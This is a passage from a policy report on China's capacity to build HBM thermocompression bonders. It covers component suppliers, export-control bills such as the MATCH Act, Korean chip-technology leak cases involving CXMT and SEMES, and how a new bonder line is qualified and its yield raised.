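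Quick buys a lot, but from many suppliers, which should make it harder to cut off. Its five largest suppliers provided only 9% of its purchases, and the largest only 2%. These figures cover the whole company, which mainly makes soldering equipment, so the bonder business could still depend on particular suppliers. The largest supplier received RMB 10.1 million, equal to 40% of the cost of the materials in all the die-bonding machines Quick sold that year. A supplier's share of spending is also a poor guide to its importance, because the lack of a cheap heater can delay an expensive machine.

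Suzhou Lieqi, which makes machines that place chips in optical modules, is a better guide. It had 20% of the world market for such machines in 2025, more than any other company, according to its share prospectus, *招股说明书（注册稿）* (2026). It claims an accuracy of 3 micrometres on real products, not far from the 1.5 to 2 micrometres of Hanmi's HBM bonders. It is also at least the third Chinese company to have a thermocompression bonder in trials at a customer's site.

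About a third of Lieqi's 2025 materials spending went on mechanical parts such as motors and stages (sliding platforms that position things), and another third on electrical parts such as drives and controllers. Most of the rest went on frames and other machined parts. Its five largest suppliers provided 20% of its purchases, down from 31% in 2023, and it says it has several suppliers for most of its key parts.

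Lieqi also more than tripled its purchases in 2025, from RMB 273 million to RMB 862 million, while the average prices it paid for motors, drives and sensors fell. If these parts had been scarce, their prices would normally have risen. The average motor price fell 28%, which Lieqi attributes partly to replacing imported motors with Chinese ones.

Lieqi still buys some of its stages from Japan. One of its main suppliers, Nanyang, is an agent for Chuo Precision, and another, Jinwei, is an agent for Kohzu Precision. Lieqi bought RMB 25.9 million ($3.6 million) of stages from Nanyang in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before. So Lieqi's record shows that a Chinese company can expand quickly when it can import parts, but not how well it would cope without them.

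Lieqi doesn't seem very worried about trade friction, which it lists last of four operating risks in a section ordered roughly by importance. But a company selling shares has some reason to play this risk down.

### The main parts and their makers

The table lists some well-known foreign makers of each part. The performance figures are rough, and most follow from the accuracy and speed of the machines in earlier sections.

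| Part | What the machine needs from it | Some foreign makers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear motors | Start and stop the head quickly, without overshooting | Yaskawa (Japan), Kollmorgen (US) | Widely available |
| Air bearings and precision stages | Move in a line that is straight to 1 or 2 micrometres | Chuo and Kohzu (Japan), New Way (US) | Lieqi designs air-bearing platforms but imports some stages |
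| Position encoders | Read position to about 0.1 micrometres, or a few nanometres for hybrid bonding | Heidenhain (Germany), Renishaw (UK) | Available, but probably weaker at the top end |
| Cameras and lenses | Locate marks to a fraction of a micrometre | Basler (Germany), Keyence (Japan) | Widely available, for example from Hikrobot |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate many motors, thousands of times a second | ACS (Israel), Aerotech (US) | Googol sells them; Quick develops its own |
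| Force sensors | Detect a light touch, then control up to 300 newtons | Kistler (Switzerland) | Available, at least for light forces |
| Fast ceramic heaters | Heat evenly at 200°C per second or more | Kyocera (Japan), Watlow (US) | Quick and Lieqi develop their own; Chinese machines heat more slowly |
| Grinding spindles | Turn a wheel at high speed without wobbling | DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan), mainly for their own machines | Hwatsing is developing its own |
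| Diamond wheels | Remove silicon quickly with little damage | DISCO and Asahi Diamond (Japan) | Hwatsing is developing its own |
| Plasma sources | Activate surfaces or cut wafers, evenly and cleanly | Advanced Energy and MKS (US) | Naura and AMEC already build plasma machines |

### Parts that move, measure and press

A linear motor pushes the head along a row of magnets, without a screw or belt that could stretch. Lieqi claims that its newest gantry, the moving beam that carries the head, accelerates at four to six times the acceleration of gravity. It achieved this partly by making the beam a third of the weight of a conventional one. It also replaced the usual aluminium with a silicon-aluminium alloy that expands less as it warms. An air bearing supports moving parts on a thin film of compressed air, so they don't rub against other surfaces. Lieqi says its air-bearing guides are straight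 to within 1.5 micrometres, and that it is one of the few Chinese companies to use them in machines for optical modules.

An encoder gives the controller the head's position. It reads fine lines on a strip of glass or metal and estimates positions between them. Foreign makers probably have their clearest lead in encoders, but a thermocompression bonder doesn't need the best one. In the earlier example, four independent errors combined to about 1.1 micrometres. Adding an encoder error of 0.1 micrometres would increase the total by less than 1%, and an error of 0.3 micrometres would increase it by about 4%. A hybrid bonder accurate to 0.2 micrometres couldn't use the encoder with the larger error, so losing access to foreign encoders would hurt hybrid bonding more than thermocompression bonding.

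Cameras are easier to replace because software makes up for some of their limitations. It can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. In machines accurate to 1.5 micrometres, Lieqi uses a prism to line up the two parts just before they meet, then checks the result with glass test chips. Its largest supplier of drives and controllers in 2025 was Xingwei, but it is unclear whether Xingwei makes these parts or resells foreign ones.

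Force sensors don't seem to be a serious obstacle either. Lieqi says its head can control forces as small as the weight of 5 grams, or about 0.05 newtons, and change the pressure five times within 200 milliseconds. An HBM bonder's force range starts at around 3 newtons. Pressing evenly with up to 300 newtons while the head heats up is harder, but that depends more on the head's design than on the sensor.

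### Fast heaters

The heater is usually a small ceramic plate with a metal track inside it. A plate 20 millimetres square and 3 millimetres thick takes about 3 joules to warm by one degree, so heating it at 350°C per second takes about a kilowatt. The plate must not crack, and it must cool again within seconds.

This limits the choice of material. *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007), an article in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, compares alumina, a common ceramic, with aluminium nitride. Alumina conducts heat less well and expands more, and in the article's model it was under about three times as much stress. However, the use of aluminium nitride is public knowledge. Lieqi uses it, along with silicon carbide, and Cerameric advertises an aluminium nitride heater for bonding chips, with a temperature sensor and cooling, in *SEMIXICON Aluminum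 Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater*.

The whole head around the heater is probably harder to build. In 2007 a typical die bonder heated at 100°C per second and took 7 to 15 seconds to heat and cool. In 2014 Colosimo and colleagues still gave the same range for thermocompression bonders on the market, and presented a new way of heating and cooling as the solution. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* combines the heater, cooler and temperature sensor in a single tool, according to its product page. A company that buys a good ceramic plate still has to cool it quickly and keep its heat away from the parts that position the die.

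Chinese machines are behind in heating speed. Lieqi gives a maximum of 100°C per second for its thermocompression head, the typical rate for a die bonder in 2007. Loong's 150 is better, but less than half the 350 listed for a Kulicke & Soffa machine. So a ban on fast heaters might have little effect on Chinese makers today and would mainly make it harder for them to catch up.

Lieqi may also have reduced its dependence on an outside supplier. In 2023 it spent RMB 16.3 million, 6% of its purchases, on heated bonding stages from an unnamed company. By 2024 that company was no longer among its five largest suppliers, even though Lieqi's sales of placement machines had more than tripled. Lieqi may have started making more of these stages itself, since it describes pulse heating as its own technology, already in volume production. Or it may have stocked up in 2023.

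### Wheels, spindles and plasma sources

Diamond wheels are unusual among these parts because they wear out. A motor may last for years, but a factory has to keep buying wheels, so a ban would start to affect it once its stock ran out. The forty bonders in the earlier example need about 240,000 thinned wafers a year. Thinning them to 40 micrometres grinds away about 29 tonnes of silicon.

The factory would need few wheels. If a set of one coarse and one fine wheel lasted only 1,000 wafers, the factory would use 240 sets a year. A state that expected a ban could store several years' supply in one room. It could also take wheels from factories that thin other kinds of chips, although a wheel tuned for thick power chips might leave too much damage in a 40-micrometre die.

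China has a large synthetic-diamond industry, so a Chinese wheel maker is unlikely to run short of grit. It may have more trouble getting the binder right and making wheels that perform consistently.

DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu have long built spindles for their own machines, and a newcomer cannot easily buy that experience. But polishing can correct some of a grinder's errors, so an inferior spindle might still be good enough for HBM.

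Plasma sources matter mainly for hybrid bonding and for cutting thin wafers. Naura and AMEC have built plasma etching machines for years. They may still import some power supplies, but they have engineers who can test replacements. Activating a surface for hybrid bonding is also probably less demanding than etching a deep, narrow hole.

### Which denials would hurt most

Denying a part works best if few companies make it, a replacement would take a long time to develop, and other industries hardly use it. The ranking below is a rough judgement because there is little public evidence on how long most substitutions would take.

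| Rank | Part | Few suppliers? | Slow to replace? | Little used elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast heaters and the heads around them | Partly | Yes, at the highest speeds | Mostly |
| 2 | Diamond wheels for thinning silicon | Yes | Probably | Partly; factories thin many kinds of chips |
| 3 | Grinding spindles | Partly | Probably | Partly |
| 4 | Top-end encoders | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5 | Air bearings and precision stages | No | Partly | No |
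| 6 | Plasma sources | Partly | Partly | No |
| 7 | Motion controllers | No | No | No |
| 8 | Motors, cameras and force sensors | No | No | No |

Use in other industries matters so much because it determines whether anyone can tell what a part is for. Encoders and linear motors also go into machine tools, medical scanners and printers. The seller of an encoder usually doesn't know whether it will end up in a bonder, and may deal only with an agent.

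The order would also be small. If each of the forty bonders has 20 moving stages, the programme would need 800. At the average price Lieqi paid for stages in 2025, its purchases from Nanyang alone would come to nearly 10,000 stages. Even if Japanese stages cost five times the average, it would have bought almost 2,000. An order for a secret bonder programme could therefore easily pass for an optical-module toolmaker's expansion.

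A ban on such parts would also hurt the countries imposing it. To keep encoders away from bonder makers, they would have to either restrict sales to much of Chinese industry, which would anger their own exporters and encourage Chinese competitors, or trust buyers to be honest about what the encoders are for, which would make the ban easy to evade. A state cut off from its suppliers could still take encoders out of machines it already owned.

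### Rules on exporting parts

US rules have restricted sales of parts to Chinese makers of chip equipment since 2022. The rules focus on front-end equipment, the machines that pattern, coat and etch wafers. It is unclear how far they cover a motor or heater for a packaging machine. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of equipment, according to The Next Web. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after the act was introduced in April 2026, found no substantive update to the equipment controls since December 2024.

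The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. Its stated purpose covers chipmaking equipment "and components therefor", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) lists Hwatsing among the companies that should lose access to items made with US technology. It also states that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from US or allied components. That passage sets out an aim and would not by itself ban anything.

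The April committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls on the US government to align controls on equipment and components with its allies. It would also require a list of "chokepoint" equipment within 90 days of the bill becoming law, updated yearly for five years. A June amendment in the House repeated the language on components.

A US bill would require the Commerce Department to act alone if allies made no progress within 150 days, according to the office of its Senate sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill would extend US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods that use US software, technology or components. That could matter a great deal for parts, because a Japanese stage or a German encoder may well contain an American chip.

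CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies the bill's primary targets as leading lithography and equipment suppliers such as ASML, Nikon and Canon, so packaging isn't the bill's main concern. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the bill would be part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. In early December, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in the defence bill.

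### Complete heads and spare parts

Controls on packaging parts would work best if they covered assemblies made specifically for bonding. A complete bond head has few other uses, and its maker can stamp it with a serial number and record where it goes. An agreement could therefore track bond heads much as it would track whole bonders. Otherwise, a state could import the hardest part of a bonder and build the rest. Tracking them wouldn't stop Quick or Lieqi from developing their own heads, which both are already doing.

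Spare parts for foreign bonders come closest to meeting all three tests. A replacement head for a Hanmi bonder probably fits only Hanmi's machines, and few companies other than Hanmi could supply one soon. The MATCH Act would cut off all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to facilities run by CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers. Without spares, their imported bonders would gradually become less accurate and break down more often. The factories could keep some bonders running with parts taken from others, so their capacity would probably shrink over months or years.

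Cutting off spares would therefore strain China's existing production. Like a ban on whole machines, it would also push memory makers towards domestic toolmakers. For a state that already has working prototypes, losing foreign heaters and wheels might add months of redesign and testing, or perhaps a year or two if its own versions proved unreliable. Losing foreign motors and cameras would probably add very little.

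## What reverse engineering, hired engineers and stolen documents can transfer

A state cut off from suppliers can still learn from the foreign machines it owns, from documents, and from people who have worked for the leading companies. Taking a machine apart reveals most of its mechanical design, and documents can supply much of the recipe for using it. The judgement needed to fix the process when it fails comes mostly from experienced engineers. China already has its own thinning machines and bonders, at least as prototypes, so it would probably gain most from hiring engineers who have run production lines for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

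### Design, recipe and judgement

The design of a thermocompression bonder includes the shape and materials of the bond head, the motors and sensors, and the control software. The recipe is the list of settings for a particular product, such as how fast to heat the die and how hard to press. Engineers need judgement when a line that had been making good stacks starts making bad ones. They can't tell from the recipe whether the cause is an ageing heater, a new batch of film, wafers that warp more than usual, or something else.

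Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, skill that people have and documents do not capture. Engineers can later write some of it down. SK hynix's engineers needed judgement to work out that changing the order of the dies would prevent bad joints, but anyone can now read that in their paper.

The table gives a rough idea of what each source can supply.

| Source | Design | Recipe | Judgement |
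|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a machine apart | Most of the mechanics, little of the software | Very little | None |
| Running a purchased machine | How it behaves | Settings that work on it | Some, with practice |
| Patents | The main ideas | Very little | None |
| Confidential documents | Drawings and tolerances | Much of it | A little, from records of past faults |
| A toolmaker's engineers | Much of it | Some | How to fix the machine |
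| A memory maker's engineers | Very little | Much of it | How to fix the process |

### What taking a machine apart reveals

Engineers who dismantle a bonder can measure its parts, analyse the alloys and ceramics, and read the suppliers' names on the motors and sensors. Published patents, which anyone can read, can help them understand what they find. Hanmi and Hanwha are in court over bonder patents, according to DIGITIMES's *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*, but a state under embargo would have little reason to respect such patents.

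Tolerances are harder to work out. If a shaft is 20.003 millimetres wide, the maker may accept anything from 19.99 to 20.01, or may reject any shaft more than 0.004 away from 20. Measuring the same part in several machines would help, but it wouldn't explain why the limit is there. Similarly, a slot in a bracket could save weight, let air through or keep heat away from a camera. If it blocks heat and the copiers leave it out, their machine will drift as it warms up, and they may spend months finding out why.

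The control software is even harder to learn from. Engineers may be able to copy the code off the controller, but it is machine code, so understanding it well enough to change it takes a long time. An unchanged copy would probably run only on the same electronics, which a cut-off state might be unable to buy.

Each bonder also has its own small bends and misalignments. The maker measures them and stores a table of corrections in the machine. Copying that table to another bonder could make it less accurate. If each machine's own errors are typically 3 micrometres and are independent of the other's, the copied corrections would leave an error of

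√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 micrometres,

compared with 3 if the copiers had corrected nothing. They need the method for producing the table, including what to measure, at what temperatures, and how often to repeat it. Dismantling the machine reveals little of this. An engineer who used to calibrate bonders for a living could explain it in an afternoon, though setting up the equipment would take longer.

### Former employees who copied machines

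Most of the known Korean leaks concern processes for making chips. The best public evidence on copying chipmaking machines comes from cases involving wafer-cleaning machines made by SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary.

In 2023 prosecutors charged five people over SEMES technology, according to Choi's *Prosecutors Indict Five Suspects for Overseas Leakage of Core Technology*. The main suspect had left SEMES in 2016 and started his own equipment company in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that he obtained drawings of SEMES's most advanced cleaner, which dries wafers with carbon dioxide under high pressure, from the head of a partner company. They also accused the group of compiling robot settings and the chemical mixtures that Samsung's factories used in SEMES machines. If the allegations are true, the suspect's company had designs, recipes and experienced people.

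Prosecutors said the company exported 20 cleaning machines between December 2019 and July 2022 for about 119.3 billion won. Each sold for about 6 billion won on average, twice the price of a Hanmi HBM bonder. The Asia Business Daily, reporting on a related case, gave a figure of 14 machines worth 71 billion won and dated the founder's alleged use of SEMES's secrets to March 2018. By that account, the first export came just 21 months after he began using them.

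This was fast, but the conditions were unusually good. The team already knew the machines and worked in South Korea, close to SEMES's own suppliers. It also seems to have started with ordinary wet-cleaning machines. It allegedly got the drawings of the carbon dioxide cleaner only in June 2021, and it is unclear whether the team ever sold one. SEMES had spent 12 years and about 35 billion won developing that machine.

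The business allegedly continued after police arrested the founder in May 2022. Prosecutors accused his brother of exporting more equipment and later sending parts to China, where local factories assembled them. If so, others could build the machines without the founder once the drawings existed.

In a similar case, the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences in June 2025 for a vice president and other employees of an SK hynix supplier, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*. They had obtained drawings of the same SEMES cleaner through former SEMES staff and used them to develop machines for export to China. It is unclear how well those machines worked.

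There seems to be no public case of anyone taking a thermocompression bonder design to China. The closest case is a dispute within South Korea. An engineer who had worked on Hanmi's bonders left for a competitor in 2021, and the Suwon High Court later banned the engineer from using or disclosing Hanmi's technical information, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor's Final Victory in 'Unfair Competition Prohibition' Case*. The competitor was apparently Hanwha. In the Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Precision Machinery "Hanmi Semiconductor's False Patent Infringement Claims*, Hanwha denies hiring a Hanmi researcher to get trade secrets and says the lawsuit was only against the individual.

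Hanwha's bonder reached SK hynix around 2025, about four years after the engineer moved. It is unclear whether the hire helped. If it did, Hanwha still needed several years, even with Korean suppliers nearby and one of the world's best HBM makers as a customer.

### A recipe copied by hand

The largest Korean case concerns DRAM. Prosecutors say that in September 2016 an engineer named Park, who was about to leave Samsung for CXMT, hand-copied the process for Samsung's newest DRAM into a notebook. The document he allegedly copied, a "process recipe plan", lists about 600 steps with the equipment and settings for each. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won ($1.08 billion) developing the process, according to Diep Anh (2025), *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

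In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against ten people. They had already charged some of them earlier that year, including a former Samsung manager named Jeon in May and three CXMT developers in October, as Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).

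Jeon denied the charges throughout his trial but admitted wrongdoing on appeal in September, according to 채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. He testified that CXMT's first recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM was poor. After Park joined, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe and then hardly changed the sequence of steps. In 2018 CXMT ordered equipment worth 1.5 trillion won all at once. Jeon, who worked on equipment investment there, said no company would do that without a proven recipe, and that he was certain the recipe was Samsung's.

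Jeon has a reason to please the court, and his certainty rests partly on inference. Most of the other defendants deny knowing about a stolen recipe and argue that former Samsung engineers put the process together from experience and memory. This dispute matters much less for estimating replication time than for deciding their guilt, because either way CXMT got a working recipe by hiring people. Prosecutors say CXMT's documents match Samsung's by 98.2%, though it is unclear how they calculated this.

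Even with Samsung's process steps, CXMT did not begin mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, about seven years after Park allegedly copied them and five years after the large equipment order. Samsung had developed the process from scratch in five years. The comparison is a bit unfair to CXMT, which also had to build a company and a factory. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports Jeon's testimony that CXMT lacked even basic laboratory facilities at the start. CXMT was also making other memory before 2023.

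Still, CXMT must have spent much of those years getting a known recipe to work. Prosecutors say a second development team, led by former Samsung employees, tested and validated the process. Chen and Hsiao report that CXMT paid the three developers charged in October three to five times their Samsung salaries. It would hardly have paid that much if the notebook had been enough.

A stolen recipe would probably help less under a cutoff than it helped CXMT. In 2018 CXMT could still order foreign machines, so it could follow a recipe written for them. A state with only its own bonders would have to adapt it. For example, if the recipe required faster heating than PrecisioNext's Loong can provide, engineers would have to develop a new temperature profile by trial and error.

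### What people added to Qimonda's documents

CXMT also acquired a large amount of technology legally, much of it from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes what CXMT got from patents, documents and people.

A patent-licensing company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 for around 30 million euros, then licensed many of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT was three years old by then, and its engineers could have read the patents from the beginning, so the licence mainly protected CXMT from lawsuits.

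CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT built on Qimonda's design for a memory cell, which saves space and reduces leakage by placing the wire that switches each transistor in a trench below the surface. But Qimonda had developed the cell for chips of the 46-nanometre class, and its engineers stopped writing the documents in 2009, so they didn't cover how to shrink the cell to 18 nanometres. This fits Jeon's testimony that CXMT's first recipe for 18-nanometre chips was poor, assuming the company had the documents by then.

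CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda and had led early development of the type of cell CXMT uses. Wang and colleagues argue that he could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep, which to drop, and how to get a laboratory design into volume production. Documents rarely contain such advice, because engineers tend to record the design they chose and not the ones they abandoned. But Wang and colleagues give no example of a decision he changed, so it is hard to say how much time he saved.

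Ping Er-xuan, CXMT's vice president for assessing future technology, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Qimonda had employed 400 to 500 engineers at a research centre in Xi'an. Another Chinese company took over the centre, but Wang and colleagues say CXMT benefited as engineers left it.

CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating losses of about RMB 36.65 billion ($5 billion). Even with documents, experienced staff and foreign machines, it needed nearly a decade and a patient local government to get there. A bonder programme should take less time, because a DRAM factory is a far bigger project. But CXMT got the documents and the recipe fairly early and spent most of the time making them work, and a bonder programme would probably follow the same pattern.

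Another Chinese company, Chengdu Gaozhen, apparently made less progress. Prosecutors charged two of its executives with transferring a Samsung DRAM process to China around September 2020, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Recent Leakage of Semiconductor Technology from China All D-RAM*. Investigators say the company used the process to make a pilot wafer, which is roughly equivalent to a prototype bonder.

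### Leaks about bonding and fixing faults

One case directly involves hybrid bonding. Kim, an SK hynix employee in China, decided in February 2022 to move to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. That May he took 77 photographs of lecture material on wafer bonding, according to the indictment reported in the Asia Business Daily's *Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad*. Prosecutors charged him in May 2025.

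The bonding material was probably not very valuable to China. The file dated from 2019, and SK hynix said it concerned wafer-to-wafer bonding, not the method the company was developing for HBM (Tsai and Chen, *Ex-SK Hynix employee charged in South Korea for leaking chip tech*). YMTC has used wafer-to-wafer bonding in its flash memory for years. The indictment didn't allege that Kim passed the photographs to a Chinese company, but he did pass on information about image sensors in his job applications.

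In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld Kim's 18-month sentence, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. Both courts convicted him of leaking trade secrets about image sensors but acquitted him over the hybrid bonding material, because it did not fully meet the government's definition of "advanced technology". 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that the appeal judges held that the definition in force at the time of the act applied.

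A less famous SK hynix case may be more relevant to yield. Prosecutors accused a Chinese former employee of printing solutions to important process problems on more than 3,000 sheets before she left, according to The Standard. The solutions allegedly helped Huawei reduce its defect rate. Such records come about as close as documents can to conveying an engineer's judgement, because they list real faults and their fixes. They would help most with faults that SK hynix had already seen, and a Chinese bonder with a different heater would also have faults of its own.

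### How much the law deters

The table shows the latest reported outcomes in the main cases. The two men named Kim are different people.

| Defendant | Subject of the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, former Samsung manager | Samsung's DRAM process, used at CXMT | 6 years and 4 months, after a retrial in April 2026 |
| Jeon, former Samsung manager | The same process | 7 years in April 2026; appeal still under way in September |
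| Kim, former SK hynix employee | Image-sensor secrets and bonding photographs | 18 months, upheld in August 2026; acquitted over hybrid bonding |
| Chinese former SK hynix employee | Solutions to process problems | 5 years on appeal in 2025, up from 18 months |
| Vice president of an SK hynix supplier | SK hynix's processes and SEMES's drawings | 18 months, final in June 2025 |
| Three researchers at a Korean company | Wafer-polishing technology, passed to a Chinese company | 18 months to 2.5 years, on appeal in June 2026 |

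South Korean courts have become stricter. Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that in the case of Kim, the former Samsung manager, the Supreme Court ruled that passing secrets between accomplices is a crime in itself, which led to the retrial and a slightly longer sentence. The Asia Business Daily's *"Leaked Industrial Technology Subject to State Protection"... Supreme Court Remands Case* reports that in May 2026, in a case about purified water for chip factories, the same court took a broad view of which technology the state protects. The acquittal over hybrid bonding three months later suggests that legal protection still has gaps for newer packaging technology.

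Punishment comes too late to protect the technology. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that ten years passed between the alleged copying and the punishment, by which time CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The paper proposes letting courts ban the use of leaked technology before prosecutors bring charges. That could stop a Korean company like the one that allegedly copied SEMES's machines, but a Korean court has no practical way to stop a factory in Hefei.

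The rewards are also large. 채 reports that, according to prosecutors, CXMT paid some of its developers 1.5 to 3 billion won ($1 to 2 million) over four to six years. An engineer who wants to go home afterwards has to weigh this pay against several years in prison, but one willing to stay in China risks much less. Park is still there, despite an Interpol notice asking police worldwide to arrest him.

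The law therefore probably makes such hiring more expensive and reduces the number of willing engineers, without stopping it. The law has even less effect on the state behind the hiring. According to TechSpot, Samsung could use the testimony to seek a US import ban on CXMT's products. That would not deter a state that was already under embargo and wanted the memory for itself, though it would worry a company that hopes to sell memory in America.

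Much of the useful knowledge can be transferred legally. Chinese citizens who have worked for foreign chipmakers can return home, and technicians trained on imported bonders can move to a domestic toolmaker. Laws against theft don't prevent people from using their general skills in a new job, and it is often hard to distinguish general skills from trade secrets.

### Which stages get shorter

China has little left to gain from stolen designs at the prototype stage, because a Chinese company, Quick, has already built a thermocompression bonder. There is no public evidence that Quick used anyone else's secrets. A state starting today with no bonder might save about a year by dismantling a foreign one and hiring a few of its designers. China could save time only on improving its machines. For example, an engineer who had worked on Hanmi's or Kulicke & Soffa's heaters would know which approaches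 had failed, and could perhaps save several months to a year in developing faster heating.

Transfers could save more time during qualification. A factory with a good HBM recipe would start with roughly the right temperatures and pressures, and people who had run such a line would recognise common faults that could otherwise each take weeks of experiments. If qualifying a bonder and its process would otherwise take two or three years, a team with this experience might save a year, though this is a guess because no public case includes a measurement of it. CXMT's HBM yields are still low despite years of recruiting from the leading memory makers, which is a reason not to guess much higher.

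Reverse engineering, hired engineers and stolen documents would only slightly speed up building a fleet of bonders. Even with stolen drawings, a factory would need time to assemble the machines and train technicians. Experienced engineers could train others and warn the state which parts wear out.

One calibration expert might be enough to teach a toolmaker the method, but a production line needs more, because someone has to be on hand whenever stacks start to fail. Hanmi kept about 60 engineers at SK hynix, which already had some of the world's most experienced HBM staff. A state that needed even 20 or 30 people with similar experience would have to recruit them from a few companies, whose managers would probably notice.

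## From a copied machine to a working production line

SK hynix ordered 12 thermocompression bonders from Hanwha Semitech in March 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*. Nine months later it was using about 50 bonders to make HBM4, none of them Hanwha's, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). The reason is unclear, but Hanwha's patent dispute with Hanmi may have contributed. *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026) reports that the bonders eventually returned Hanwha Semitech to profit in the second quarter of 2026. ASMPT was quicker, supplying about half of the HBM4 bonders within about a year of becoming an SK hynix supplier towards the end of 2024.

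Both companies were experienced toolmakers selling to one of the world's best HBM makers. A state that had just copied its first bonder would have to go through the same steps with a less proven machine and a less experienced factory.

### From delivery to volume production

Installation is the quick part. Technicians level the machine, connect its power, vacuum, gas and cooling, let its temperature settle, and calibrate it with glass dies. *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026) puts SK hynix's June 2026 order from Hanmi at about 15 machines. Hanmi had less than three months to deliver, install and test them all.

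Engineers then develop the recipe. They usually start with cheap test dies whose copper lines link all the joints into one chain, so that a single bad joint stops the current. Even five settings with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Engineers can avoid trying most of them by changing several settings at once and working out the effect of each statistically. But they have to repeat much of the work when they move from test dies to real memory, and again when they add layers. A stolen recipe would give them a better starting point.

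The memory maker then has to qualify the bonder by running ordinary batches through it and exposing the finished stacks to heat, damp and repeated temperature changes. One common test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If stacks start failing in the fifth week, the engineers have to find the cause, fix it and begin the test again. A government could not shorten the test by paying for more ovens. The companies that buy the memory then test it with their own processors, which can reveal further problems.

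During the ramp-up, the factory adds machines and tries to raise the yield. Samsung's HBM4 is a useful benchmark for how fast an expert can do this. Its yield rose from below 60% in February 2026, when mass production began, to 80% by August, ahead of Samsung's year-end target, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). But Samsung had already mass-produced several generations of HBM. A newcomer would probably start with a lower yield and face several problems at once, some of them hiding others.

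### How stacks fail

Four kinds of failure are especially common.

| Failure | Possible causes | How engineers can find it | What they might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked die | Grinding damage, rough peeling from the tape, too much force on contact | Infrared or acoustic microscope, electrical test | Finer grinding, slower peeling, gentler contact |
| Warped die | Layers on the die that shrink by different amounts, uneven heating | Optical measurement of the die's height | Temperature profile, order of the dies |
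| Void | Trapped air, leftover flux, film that hardens too early | Acoustic microscope | Pressure, heating rate, cleaning |
| Misaligned die | Heat drift, sliding while the solder is molten | Infrared or X-ray microscope | Calibration, timing of the force |

Most failures have several possible causes, some of them outside the bonder, such as grinding damage. Factories therefore record where each die came from on its wafer, which bond head placed it, and how the force and temperature changed during the bond. If the cracked dies mostly come from the edge of the wafer, engineers would suspect the grinding. If one bond head placed most of them, its heater or its grip on the die is more likely at fault. If the misaligned dies are the first ones after each pause, the machine is probably still warming up.

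These records are more useful when the factory makes many stacks. A fault that affects one stack in 500 might appear twice in a pilot run of 1,000 stacks, too few times to show a pattern. A line making 1,000 stacks a day would produce about 60 examples in a month.

### Why inspection limits the pace of learning

A bonder can make stacks much faster than engineers can find out what is wrong with them. To be reasonably sure whether a new setting raises the success rate of each bond from 97% to 98%, engineers would need to make about 500 eight-layer stacks with each of the old and new settings. That takes 8,000 dies, which a bonder placing 500 an hour could stack in 16 hours.

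An electrical test could quickly show how many stacks had failed, but often not why. If each detailed X-ray scan took half an hour, one machine would need three weeks of continuous work to scan every stack. In practice, the engineers would scan only a sample and risk missing the rarer faults.

Other tools are faster, but each can miss defects. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared microscope can check the alignment of a die the bonder has just placed, except where metal blocks the view. An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the stack and detects echoes from voids. It works less well on taller stacks, because echoes from the upper layers obscure those from the lower ones. Engineers can also cut a stack open to look at the joints directly, but this destroys the stack and shows only one slice.

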